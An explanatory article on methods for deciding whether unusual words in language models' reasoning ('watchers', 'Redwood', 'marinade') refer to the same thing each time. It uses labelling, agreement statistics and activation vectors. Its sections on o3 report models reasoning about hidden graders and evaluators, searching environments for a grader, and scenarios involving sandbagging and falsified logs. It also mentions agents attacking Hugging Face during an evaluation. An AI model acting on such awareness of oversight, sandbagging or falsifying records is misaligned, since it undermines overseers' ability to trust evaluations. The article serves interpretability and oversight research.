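# Deciding whether a language model's unusual word refers to the same thing each time it is used

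## What it means for a word to have a stable referent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of what the model is taking into account. Some models repeatedly use certain words in this reasoning, such as "watchers", "vantage", "marinade" and "Redwood", in ways that no dictionary covers. A reader's conclusions from such a word should depend on whether it refers to the same thing each time.

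Suppose a model writes during a coding task that "watchers" may check its work, and writes much the same while filling in a survey and while playing a game against an opponent. The tasks are unrelated. "Watchers" might refer to the same people in all three, a program that scores the output, a different checker in each task, or nobody in particular. The example is simplified, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports finding the word in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model.

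### Tokens, layers and activations

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It produces tokens one at a time, each depending on the text before it. The reasoning it writes before its answer is called a chain of thought.

A language model processes text in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, usually thousands of numbers long, called the token's activation at that layer. At the start, the activation reflects little more than which token it is. Each layer then mixes in information from earlier tokens, so "bank" after "she paid the cheque in at the" gets a different activation from "bank" after "the boat drifted towards the". Two uses of "bank" with the same meaning will also have somewhat different activations, because the words before them differ. A difference between two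 activations is therefore not evidence of a difference in meaning until someone has checked how large it is and what it correlates with.

Older systems stored a single vector, or list of numbers, for each word, so they had no such differences to study. *From Word to Sense Embeddings* (Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2018) explains that the vector for "mouse" has to sit near both "rat", because of the rodent, and "screen", because of the computer device, which pulls those two unrelated words towards each other. To find out whether "watchers" has one meaning or several, an analyst needs a separate vector for each time the word appears.

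The usual way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which measures how nearly they point in the same direction. For two lists of two numbers, a = (a₁, a₂) and b = (b₁, b₂), it is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b),

where the length of a is √(a₁² + a₂²). Take (3, 4) and (4, 3). The top line gives 12 + 12 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score exactly 1, since they point the same way although one is twice as long, and (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. The lowest possible score is −1, for opposite directions. With thousands of numbers the sums are longer and nothing else changes. No fixed score marks the point at which two uses share a meaning, so a careful analyst puts some control words, ordinary words with known meanings, through the same procedure and sees what they score.

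### Words, occurrences, senses and referents

Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose" contains three words or ten, depending on how one counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* resolves the puzzle by separating a word from its occurrences: there are three words in the line ("a", "is" and "rose"), and "rose" occurs four times. An occurrence of "watchers" is likewise one use of it at one place in one text. (Philosophers call a particular written or spoken instance of a word a "token", which has nothing to do with the tokens of a language model. One occurrence of an unusual word may take up several of those.)

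A word's sense is its meaning, which many occurrences can share, while its referent is the thing, person, group or property that a particular occurrence picks out. "The referee" means, roughly, the person in charge of this match. It has that sense every time, but it refers to Ms Okafor on Saturday and Mr Lind on Sunday. If someone collected a thousand occurrences of "the referee" from match reports and found that they were all used the same way, that would be good evidence that the phrase has one sense, but no evidence that it always refers to the same person.

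The word "I" works in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) describes the philosopher David Kaplan's account, on which "I" has a constant rule of use (it refers to the speaker) but picks out a different person depending on who says it. Philosophers have long disputed how words get their referents, but whichever account is right, a word's sense can stay the same while its referent changes.

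The word "watchers" could mean "whoever checks this output" in every task and still refer to a hidden set of tests in one task and a review board in another. In a third task there may be no checker, in which case the word refers to nothing. The OpenAI post says explicitly that a model can reason about oversight and be wrong about what oversight exists. Activations might show that the model treats two occurrences of the word alike, but finding out whether a checker existed requires looking at how the task was set up.

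### The possible verdicts

An investigation of a word like this can end in several ways.

| Verdict | Everyday example | What "watchers" would then be |
|---|---|---|
| One referent | "Mount Kilimanjaro" | The same team or program in every task |
| Role term | "the referee" | Whoever or whatever checks the work in the task at hand |
| Several senses | "bank", for money and beside a river | Graders in some texts, characters in a story in others |
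| One general or vague sense | "aunt" (general), "bald" (vague) | Anything connected with checking, with no finer distinction or no sharp edge |
| Sense changed during training | "broadcast", once a way of sowing seed | Onlookers within the task early on, overseers outside it later |
| No referent | "Santa Claus"; the "like" in "it was, like, cold" | A checker that exists nowhere, or a verbal habit |

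A word can have a single meaning even if its occurrences sort neatly into two groups. "Aunt" covers a mother's sister and a father's sister, but its one meaning leaves the side of the family open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) calls this generality and says that people often mistake it for ambiguity. One of its examples is "filet mignon", which does not specify cooked or raw, even though a diner who gets it raw will protest that this was not what he meant and a butcher's customer will not. Similarly, if some occurrences of "watchers" were about human reviewers and the rest were about automated tests, that alone would not show that the word had two senses.

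A word is vague if it has borderline cases. For example, some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and no further fact about the word "bald" settles it. A word can be ambiguous without being noticeably vague, as "bat" is in both of its meanings. A polysemous word has several related senses, but even specialists can't always decide whether a word is polysemous. One can be in a car, in trouble or in therapy, and the entry on ambiguity leaves open whether "in" has several senses or a single very general one about containment. I would be surprised if invented words in a chain of thought were easier to classify than "in".

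A word can lack a referent in two ways. "Santa Claus" has enough meaning for people to agree on what he would look like, but he doesn't exist. A filler word adds no meaning where it occurs, though it may still affect what the model writes next. A name can also have several referents, since two people can both be called Boris, and the reader then has to ask which one is meant, as with "bank". The same is true of "Redwood", which is a tree and also part of the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

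One word can fall under more than one of these headings. The entry on ambiguity gives "My uncle wonders if I am parked where the bank begins" as an example of a sentence that is general, ambiguous, vague and context-dependent at once. Whether a word has a single sense can also depend on the kind of text. "Mouse" has one sense in a vet's notes and another in a computer helpdesk's records, so a mixture of the two would show two senses where each source has one. For text from a model, the relevant differences include the task and the checkpoint, which is the version of the model saved at a particular point in training. The summary of The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a podcast interview with Schoen, describes the odd vocabulary as shifting with context "without ever settling into a stable dictionary". This is a secondhand account of a researcher's impression and includes no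 measurement. If it is right, a conclusion about "watchers" in general will often be less useful than one about "watchers" in coding tasks at a late checkpoint.

### Why asking the model does not settle it

Asking a model what it means by "watchers" may not reveal what the word referred to in an earlier, puzzling passage, though the model will usually give a fluent answer. The question creates a new occurrence of the word in a new context, and the model that answers is often a later checkpoint than the one that wrote the passage. Experiments also give reason to doubt that models have good access to their own use of language.

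Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. They measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability, and separately asked the model which was better English. Both methods picked the grammatical sentence well above chance, but the two agreed only weakly, with a kappa of about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model, as one would expect if it had no special access to itself.

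Another kind of test puts a concept into the model and asks about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations on a prompt containing a concept and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. He then added the difference back into the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which have since been superseded, did best of the models he tested. Under the most favourable settings, they detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey thinks the ability may improve as models do.

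*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials at its most responsive layer, and it never reported one when nothing had been injected. It did not name the right concept more than 13.9% of the time at any layer. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". A model can therefore correctly report that something unusual is present but make up what it is, and the made-up answer may just be the one it produces most readily. For "watchers", that answer might be "the people who evaluate me", regardless of what the word meant in the original passage.

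The closest experiment to this question is by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They taught a small model, Gemma-3-4B, new words by training only the vector for each word on examples, such as answers one sentence long. Then they asked the model what each word meant and tested whether its explanation had the same effect when it replaced the word. Long descriptions reproduced on average 83% of the intended change in behaviour, against 92% for the new words themselves. The first synonym the model offered reproduced 25%. Some long descriptions did much worse than average. The one for a word that made the model use "like" very often reproduced only 32%.

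One synonym for the single-sentence word was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from about 43 sentences to about 16, even though the synonym looks like a mistake. Human readers evidently can't judge these explanations well by how plausible they seem.

None of these experiments asked a model about an odd word from its own chain of thought, and a current frontier model might do better than the ones they used. Still, Hewitt and colleagues' procedure suggests a sensible way to treat the model's answer, as a gloss, or proposed paraphrase, that someone then has to test. Even a gloss that passes the test gives only the word's sense, not its referent. If "watchers" means "whoever checks this output", we still don't know who that is.

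### What a wrong verdict costs

A reader of transcripts who takes "Redwood" to mean Redwood Research will naturally conclude that the model believes this outside organisation is testing it, and that the belief is usually false. METR, which evaluates frontier models, drew a similar conclusion about GPT-5. The OpenAI post questions whether the model was mistaken, because "Redwood" seems to refer to nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. On that reading, the model doesn't hold the belief about Redwood Research, and looking for the source of that belief would be a waste of time.

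A reader can also make the opposite error and miss reasoning about oversight. In a task built around a game, "scoreboard" seems to be part of the game, even if the model is using the word for whatever grades the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" took extensive manual review to spot. They also found that these words referred to outside oversight more often as training went on. A count that overlooked them would therefore tend to miss the most at late checkpoints, and could make a real increase in such reasoning look smaller than it was.

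## What reading the transcripts has shown

To find out what "watchers" refers to, someone has to read each passage where it occurs and write down what it refers to there. Outsiders can do little else with closed models such as o3 and GPT-5, because they have no access to the activations and usually see only a summary of the reasoning text. People who do have the activations should still start by reading, because they can't interpret a group of vectors until they know what the passages behind it are about.

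### How to label occurrences

Suppose an analyst has collected 100 passages containing "watchers" and suspects that the word came to refer to outside oversight as training went on. Labellers who know this will tend to read ambiguous passages from late in training as referring to oversight. The analyst should keep the suspicion from them, remove anything that shows which checkpoint a passage came from, and shuffle the passages. Mixing in some passages that contain a control word, such as "reviewers", also helps to hide which word is under study.

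The labellers need a description of the task. If a scenario includes a review board, they can't judge whether "watchers" means that board unless they know it exists.

Two people should then read the passages separately and write down, in their own words, what the word refers to in each one, if anything. They can sort the answers into categories later, because someone given only "inside the scenario" and "outside the scenario" will pick one even when the word doesn't refer to anything.

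The categories should include both "nothing" and "cannot tell". In one excerpt in the OpenAI post, a model that has been told not to use code writes about whether anyone would notice if it did: "They can inspect vantage of conversation". "They" are presumably whoever monitors the model. "Vantage" might mean the record of the conversation or the monitor's view of it, or it might add nothing, since the sentence works just as well without it. This passage should be labelled "cannot tell", because one passage isn't enough to show that the word refers to nothing.

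### Measuring agreement

Two labellers will agree on some passages by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which they agree. The other term, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each of them handed out labels at random, using each label as often as they really did. Take these invented results for the 100 passages:

| | B: outside | B: inside | B: cannot tell | A's total |
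|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: outside | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| A: inside | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| A: cannot tell | 5 | 4 | 11 | 20 |
| B's total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 40 + 20 + 11 = 71 passages, so observed agreement (pₒ) is 0.71. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for "outside", 0.3 × 0.3 for "inside" and 0.2 × 0.2 for "cannot tell", which adds up to 0.38. Kappa is then (0.71 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.53.

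That is a middling value, and the control word, "reviewers", helps to explain it. If the same two people reach 0.9 on "reviewers", the problem is probably with "watchers", which may be vague or may often refer to nothing. If they reach only 0.55 on "reviewers" too, the problem is more likely to be in the instructions or the passages. The 11 passages that both people marked "cannot tell" are also worth reporting separately, because they raise kappa without showing what the word refers to.

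Kappa can be very low even when two people nearly always agree. Suppose two labellers each mark 95 of 100 passages "outside" and 5 "inside", and both mark the same 91 passages "outside" and the same 1 "inside". They agree 92% of the time, but they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.16. The labels then show that most uses are "outside", but they don't reliably identify which ones are "inside".

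A high kappa doesn't make the labels correct either. Two AI safety researchers might both read every "Redwood" as Redwood Research because that is the Redwood they know. Their labels would agree almost perfectly but could still be wrong.

### "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" in o3

The OpenAI post has the most direct published evidence on what these words refer to. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared checkpoints of o3 from part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and behaviour that earns high reward becomes more likely. This part aimed to make the model more capable and came before any safety training.

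The paper studies metagaming, its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a scenario. Its analysis of words uses five scenarios from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. What a word like "watchers" might mean within the story differs from scenario to scenario. The last column below is inferred from the scenario descriptions.

| Scenario | What the model faces | Who might be watching within the story |
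|---|---|---|
| Powerseeking Survey Falsification | It fills in a private survey about upgrades, then has to give a copy to a board that refuses upgrades to power-seeking models | The AI Safety Review Board |
| Sandbagging QA (No Goal) | It answers questions after learning that a high score has an unwelcome consequence, such as not being deployed | Whoever scores the answers |
| Impossible Coding Task | It works on a software problem that has no solution and may falsely claim success | Whoever reviews the code |
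| Log Falsification | It has to record values above a permitted threshold, under pressure to alter them | Whoever reads the logs |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | It plays a repeated game and tries to maximise its score | The other player |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at how often "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to something outside the story, pooling the five scenarios at each checkpoint. The model rarely used these words in its reasoning early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the story. They conclude that the words' meaning changed during training.

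The rise is plausible, partly because the model also increasingly searched its working environment for a "grader" that it assumed was there. A model that searches for a grader is treating the word as the name of something it could find, so the search is better evidence of reference than a sentence containing the word would be on its own.

But "watchers" could have meant "whoever is checking this" throughout training and still come to refer to outside checkers more often, just as "the referee" keeps its meaning when it refers to different people. The model's reasoning did turn to outside checkers more often as training went on. On a set of alignment evaluations, for instance, the share of samples with a remark that the model's alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Pooling the scenarios makes it harder to tell whether the meaning changed, because a shift in which scenarios supply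 the occurrences could also change the total.

The small number of early uses is another difficulty. If "aggregator" occurred five times at some early checkpoint and two of those uses were labeled "outside", relabeling one more as "outside" would raise the share from 40% to 60%.

"Outside the story" also covers people, hidden tests and scoring programs, and the model doesn't distinguish them very carefully. In one excerpt from the survey scenario it uses "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and in one from Log Falsification it refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". So even if every label is right, the results can't show that "watchers" had one referent at the late checkpoint, only whether its referents tended to be inside or outside the story.

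It is also hard to know how far to trust the labels. The text of the post doesn't say whether people or a model assigned them, how many occurrences there were, or whether the labellers knew which checkpoint they were reading. It mentions no "cannot tell" option and gives no measure of agreement. The post reports using a monitor, an automated grader that reads the chain of thought, for the broader question of whether a sample contained metagaming at all. It attributes a small group of odd grader results to error caused by ambiguous passages. One such passage was a remark in Log Falsification that "tasks of this game" had historically revolved around ethical decisions. It isn't obvious what "this game" refers to, and a second labeller might well have disagreed with the first.

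Someone with the transcripts could fix all of this without much difficulty. If two people who don't know the hypothesis labelled a few hundred passages, the kappa for each word would be enough to tell whether the rise depends on who reads them.

### "Redwood"

"Redwood" seems to have a wider range of uses than the other words. Schoen and Nitishinskaya measured how often it appeared per 1,000 tokens in each of five scenarios and looked at how the model used it. It appeared more often than "OpenAI" across the scenarios, and its uses generally related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Some were tied to names such as "PharmaQualityBot" and "Mine Safety", mostly where the model was recalling similar tasks that it may have made up.

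The model mentions "Redwood" more often than the company that trained it. That would be odd if the word meant only Redwood Research, so the frequency is some evidence against this simplest reading. "Redwood" might instead be a loose label for anything connected with AI safety tests, or it might have a few distinct uses, for the organisation, for a family of tests and for particular remembered tasks. A list of varied but related uses fits both explanations. To choose between them, an analyst would need to know how many passages clearly belong to one use, how many fall between two, and whether labellers agree on how to classify them. The text of the post doesn't include this information.

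It is also not entirely clear which model the evidence concerns. METR said that GPT-5 wrongly credited evaluations to Redwood Research, while most of the post is about a training run of o3. Schoen and Nitishinskaya go from one to the other with the words "the model". If the counts come from o3, they make it more likely that GPT-5 also uses the word loosely, but don't establish it. METR could still have been right about some of the passages it read.

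### "Marinade"

METR saw the word "marinade" many times in GPT-5's reasoning but could not conclusively determine what it meant. Its August 2025 report on the model includes an excerpt from a task in which GPT-5 had to get a weaker model to solve coding problems. After listing several things its program should do, GPT-5 wrote that it "must ensure marinade", followed by a colon and a note about calling the weaker model.

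The excerpt allows at least three readings. "Marinade" could mean a requirement, since a specific instruction follows the colon. It could mean preparing the weaker model with a prompt, as a cook prepares meat by soaking it. Or it could be filler that adds nothing to "must ensure" and the note after the colon. More passages would help to separate these readings. If a requirement nearly always followed the word, even in tasks with no second model to prepare, the first reading would become more plausible and the second less so. The third would be harder to rule out by reading alone, because filler can also appear regularly in the same position.

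METR's conclusion amounts to "cannot tell", which should not be read as "no referent". Outsiders are also badly placed to try again. METR had to get approval for the report from OpenAI's communications and legal team, and Lucas Sato, answering readers' questions about it, listed "some longer reasoning trace extracts" among the material METR had removed. He added that the removals did not affect the report's conclusions, which is probably true of its conclusions about how dangerous GPT-5 was. But somebody studying one odd word would need those longer extracts.

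### Phrases shared among agents

The other transcripts that have attracted attention contain messages between agents, which are models that act on their own over many steps. In September 2026 Emergence, a New York company, released Emergence World 2, a study that placed ten agents in each of eight simulated worlds. Seven worlds each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and the eighth mixed several. Each run lasted 16 days, except for the Grok world, which died out on the fourth day. Agents invented expressions without being told to, and other agents adopted them.

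The counts and paraphrases below come from La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. That article doesn't name the world that produced "ledger remembers who", but The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»* places the phrase in the Mistral world.

| Phrase | World | Reported meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
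| "ledger remembers who" | Mistral | Past actions are on record and will count later | Nearly 5,000 |
| "cold read" | Mixed | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| "name-first" | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "clean null" | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

TIC's en la Web's *Lo que Emergence World 2 enseña sobre agentes de IA* (2026) describes the ledger phrase as passing between models, as though it had spread across the worlds. Gândul's *Situație îngrijorătoare. Modelele AI conversează într-un dialect „suprarealist”* agrees with The Insider that the phrase came from Mistral's agents, but puts the number of uses above 5,000. That figure counts the shorter "ledger remembers", which would include every "ledger remembers who", so both figures could be right. A phrase that belongs to one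 world can also be wrongly credited to a model. An Anthropic model wrote of a paper that "ate three cold hands", where "cold hands" are independent reviewers. The model may have been writing in the Claude world or in the mixed one, where "cold read" was common.

A large count shows that a phrase caught on, but not that the agents meant the same thing by it. The measurement that got the most press coverage was instead of how many messages an outside reader could not follow. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that human reviewers could not follow roughly 55% of messages from Gemini agents in the first days, around 50% from OpenAI's and over 40% from Claude. The Insider, which read the full report, gives 40%, 35% and 30%, and writes that the judges were language models instructed to decide whether a technically trained observer could recover the general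 sense of a message. The higher figures may be early peaks and the lower ones averages, but that would not explain why the two accounts disagree about who did the judging. The Insider's account is probably safer to rely on because it is more specific and comes from the report itself.

The ratings measure how well an outside reader understands whole messages. They don't show whether agents agree on what a word means, since agents may all understand a message that the reader finds opaque, or interpret a word differently in a message that the reader finds clear. The line about cold hands is baffling at first but easy to follow once one knows the phrase. A DeepSeek agent equates "demurrage plus oral memory" with "a valve that can't be ghosted". Demurrage is a real term for a charge on holding an asset, and SmarterArticles argues that a reader can work out what the parts of the sentence mean.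 La Nación lists it among the phrases the researchers could not understand. Both can be right, since a reader may understand every word without knowing what the valve is.

Shared meaning is easier to establish when the experimenter controls what people are talking about. Andrea Baronchelli, who has studied the spread of conventions for two decades, describes such a case in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (2026), a post on the Emergence study. In a 2015 experiment, pairs of people proposed names for the same face and earned a reward when the names matched. When a whole group settled on one name, it clearly referred to that face. The agents in Emergence's worlds had no such common object in front of them.

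What agents do after reading a phrase can partly make up for this. Baronchelli also discusses the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by agents taking part in an OpenAI evaluation. The agents coordinated on a message board, where words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" came to affect what they did. If one agent writes "STOP" and the others stop, they have understood it in roughly the same way. For "cold read", one could find the messages that ask for one and see whether an agent with no stake in the matter then carries out a check. The evidence would be stronger if this happened much less often after requests for an ordinary review.

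Agreement between agents would be stronger evidence in the mixed world than in the others. The ten agents in the Claude world all ran on the same model, so their agreement about "name-first" may reflect what that model had already learned. Even "cold read" may come partly from training, because engineers already use "cold eyes review" for a check by people who did not do the work. Baronchelli notes that Emergence ran each world only once, so nobody yet knows whether the same phrases would come up again. He also notes that some of the agents' technical jargon had no clear referent.

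If the reported meanings are correct, most of these phrases keep the same meaning but refer to something different each time. Each "cold read" is a different check by a different agent, and each "clean null" is a different missing signal. "Ledger" is the most likely to refer to one thing throughout a world, provided that the world contained a lasting record of what agents had done. According to SmarterArticles, Emergence has published the worlds' configuration files, rules and lists of tools, so an outsider could look for such a record. As of late September 2026, Emergence had not released the full transcripts, which are needed to label each use of these phrases.

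## Collecting occurrences and turning each into a vector

Someone with access to a model's activations can compare thousands of occurrences of a word, far more than two people could label by hand. They need a sample that represents how the model uses the word and an occurrence vector for each occurrence. A mistake in either can produce groups that have nothing to do with meaning. Most of the evidence on avoiding these mistakes comes from ordinary words such as "bank" in open models, and it may not fully apply to a word like "marinade".

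### Which occurrences to collect

A forum user searched one set of reasoning transcripts and found 114 occurrences of "marinade", 100 of them in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". Counting that phrase once leaves only 15 distinct contexts. The 100 copies would have very similar vectors and form a tight group, which an analyst could easily mistake for a well-defined sense.

An analyst should first merge near-identical passages, for instance by treating two passages as one if the five words on either side of the unusual word match. Recording the number of copies is still useful, because a phrase that a model repeats 100 times may be a habit. The analyst should keep passages in which the model is only quoting its instructions separate, since somebody else chose the word.

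The number of distinct contexts matters because rare senses are easy to miss. If 5% of a word's uses have a second sense, the chance that n independent occurrences include no example of it is 0.95ⁿ, which is 46% for 15 occurrences and less than 1% for 114.

If a sense accounts for 5% of a word's uses, the chance that 50 independent occurrences include at least one example of it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But one example isn't enough to tell a rare sense from a slip. The chance of getting five or more is only about 10%, and it takes roughly 160 occurrences to raise that to 90%.

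These figures assume independence, and occurrences from the same run are rarely independent. A model that has used "watchers" for a review board once will probably do so again a few lines later. If each run supplies m occurrences, and ρ is the correlation between two occurrences from the same run, then n occurrences are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones for estimating how common a sense is. For example, 200 occurrences from 20 runs, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 200 / 5.5, or about 36. Taking one occurrence from each of 50 separate runs would be better than that, and much less work.

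The sample should also cover different tasks, checkpoints and positions in the text. Position matters because an activation late in a long transcript depends on thousands of earlier tokens, while one near the start depends on little more than the task description. Long transcripts can also become repetitive, so a sample taken only from their ends would misrepresent how the word is usually used.

Taking equal numbers of occurrences from each task makes the tasks easier to compare but distorts the overall proportions. Suppose "scoreboard" occurs 900 times in games and 100 times in surveys, and the analyst takes 50 from each. If it refers to a grader in 10% of the game uses and 60% of the survey uses, it will refer to a grader in about 35% of the sample, compared with 15% of all uses (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%).

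Extra occurrences can help even when they are unlabeled. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, grouped occurrences of English words by their activations in BERT, an older model that reads in both directions. They scored the groups from 0 to 100 against senses assigned by people. Adding as many as 150 real sentences per word from Wikibooks, a collection of free textbooks, raised the score from 71.1 to 73.6. Adding sentences written by GPT-4o raised it only to 72.4. For a word that a model uses unusually, such as "marinade", the extra sentences would have to come from that model's transcripts, because textbooks use the word to talk about food.

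### Spelling variants

Two forms of a word can reach a model as quite different tokens. OpenAI's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, reportedly keeps " overshadow" (with the space before it) as one token but splits " overshadows" into " overs", "had" and "ows". The two forms share no tokens, so training could have given one an unusual use without affecting the other.

If an analyst pools the two forms, the vectors may separate by spelling. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, studied 407 English words in nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. They compared sentence pairs that used the same word with two meanings to pairs that used two different words with the same meaning. The same-word pairs were more similar in every model, with an average similarity of 0.117 versus 0.076 in the largest, LLaMA-2-70B. They measured neurons inside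 each layer, not the layer's output, so the size of the effect may differ for the vectors an analyst would normally use. It is still safer to analyse each form separately and pool them only if they behave alike.

A word that takes up several tokens has several activations. *Word Sense Induction with Hierarchical Clustering and Mutual Information Maximization* (Abdine, Kamal Eddine and colleagues, 2022) averages them, which makes sense in models like BERT because each token's activation can depend on the whole word. In a model that processes text left to right, the activation at " overs" doesn't reflect the rest of the word, which could still be "oversized". The last token's activation is the better choice there, and it is the one Ait Hou and Hwa used.

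### Control words

An analyst needs at least two control words from the same transcripts. One should have a single sense, to show how much vectors vary when the meaning stays the same. The other should have several senses, to show whether the method can detect a difference in meaning that readers agree on. If the unusual word is "watchers" and the transcripts are about coding and games, the controls might be "spreadsheet" and "match", since a match can be a game or the result of a text search.

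A stricter version of the second control simulates a rare sense. The analyst picks 95 occurrences of "match" about text searches and 5 about games, then checks whether the method finds the five. If it doesn't, finding only one group for "watchers" is only weak evidence that the word has no rare second sense.

The controls should match the odd word in frequency, so that each supplies the same number of occurrences from the same tasks and checkpoints. An approximate match is probably enough, because Ait Hou and Hwa found that frequency correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much spelling outweighed meaning. Matching "marinade" is harder because it is rare in ordinary text but common in some transcripts. No normal word is likely to match it in both, so "marinade" may need two controls, one that is common in the transcripts and another that is rare in ordinary text.

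Scores also vary by part of speech. One method that Mosolova and colleagues tested scored 75.7 for adjectives, 72.3 for nouns and 65.8 for verbs. A verb would therefore be a poor control for the noun "watchers".

### Which token to read

Most current models process text from left to right, so the activation at a word can't reflect anything that comes after it. For example, if the preceding text is the same, "watchers" has identical activations at every layer in "The watchers, who are villagers in this story" and "The watchers, who will grade this answer". Those activations therefore can't show that the word refers to different things.

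In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), Feng, Ma and colleagues demonstrated this limit with five-word sentences. They trained a small classifier to tell from one word's vector whether the sentence's subject or object was a living thing. With vectors from Llama, a family of open models that read left to right, the classifier did badly whenever the vector came from a word before the subject or object being classified. With vectors from BERT, it did well at every position.

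Whether this limit matters depends on the question. When a model writes "watchers", it has only the earlier text to work from, so the activation is a reasonable record of how it was treating the word at that moment. But a reader will often need the rest of the sentence to know what the word refers to. An analyst can record the activation at the word first and then try one of the following remedies.

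The simplest method is to read the activation at a later token, such as the full stop. This can work, but the vector may depend heavily on whatever words come last. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) tested last-token vectors on sentences with similar beginnings and different endings in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*. They could use the vectors to identify similar sentences quite accurately, until they added one random token to the end of each sentence. The vector at the full stop also represents the whole sentence, so an unusual word such as "watchers" may contribute little to it.

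A variant is to add a question about the word after the passage and read the activation there. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) describes a fixed prompt, "What is the meaning of the word", followed by the word. That prompt alone gives only one vector per word, so comparing occurrences would require putting each passage before it. Even then, the vector may reflect the answer the model is about to give rather than how it was using the word in the passage.

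Springer and colleagues' remedy is to present the text twice and read the activations from the second copy. The prompt asks the model to rewrite a sentence, then gives the same sentence again as the rewrite. When the model reaches the second "watchers", it has already read the whole passage once. In a test with Mistral-7B, they took sentences with identical first halves and used only the vectors from those halves. If the model had read each sentence only once, these vectors would have been identical. In the second copy, they were typically more similar when the second halves had similar meanings than when they didn't.

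Presenting the text twice also raised Mistral's average score by nearly ten points on a set of standard tasks for comparing texts. These tasks used whole sentences or documents, so they don't show how well the method works for a single word. Activations in the second copy may also partly reflect copying, since the model can predict each next word by looking it up in the first copy.

One can also retrain the model to read in both directions. Feng and colleagues tested Llama models that other researchers had retrained in this way. The vectors reflected later text better but earlier text worse, and they became more crowded together, a problem described below. Further training on similar and dissimilar texts mostly repaired the damage. But any retraining is a serious drawback for studying odd words, because the retrained model may no longer treat "marinade" as the original did.

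### Representing an occurrence by its substitutes

The remaining option is to describe an occurrence by the words that could replace it. *Combining Neural Language Models for Word Sense Induction* (Arefyev, Sheludko and Aleksashina, 2019) gives the example of "build". A model's substitutes include "manufacture", "assemble" and "export" when the word means making goods, and "erect" and "rebuild" when it means putting up a house.

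To get substitutes that fit both sides of the gap, they combined two models, one reading forwards and one reading backwards. For each candidate word w, they calculated a score proportional to

P(w given the left context) × P(w given the right context) / P(w).

Dividing by P(w), the word's overall frequency, keeps common words from ranking highest merely because they fit almost anywhere. Suppose "people" has a probability of 0.05 from the left and 0.04 from the right, and "reviewers" has 0.02 and 0.05. Multiplying gives 0.002 for "people" and 0.001 for "reviewers", so "people" ranks higher before the division. If "people" makes up 0.2% of all words and "reviewers" 0.01%, dividing gives final scores of 1 for "people" and 10 for "reviewers".

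Few current models read backwards, but a left-to-right model can also be used to estimate how likely a candidate word is given the text on both sides. The analyst puts each candidate in the gap and multiplies its probability given the left context by the probability of the following text given the left context and the candidate. The product is proportional to the candidate's probability given both sides. This method is slow because the model has to process the following text once for every candidate.

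The analyst then reduces each substitute to its dictionary form, so that "reviewer" and "reviewers" count as the same. The occurrence vector has one entry for each possible substitute, with less weight on those that appear in nearly every list. Anyone can see from these vectors why two occurrences came out as similar, which is harder with several thousand unlabelled numbers. The method also seems about as accurate as grouping BERT's activations. In Mosolova and colleagues' tests, an existing substitute method scored 71.0 and grouping the activations scored 71.1.

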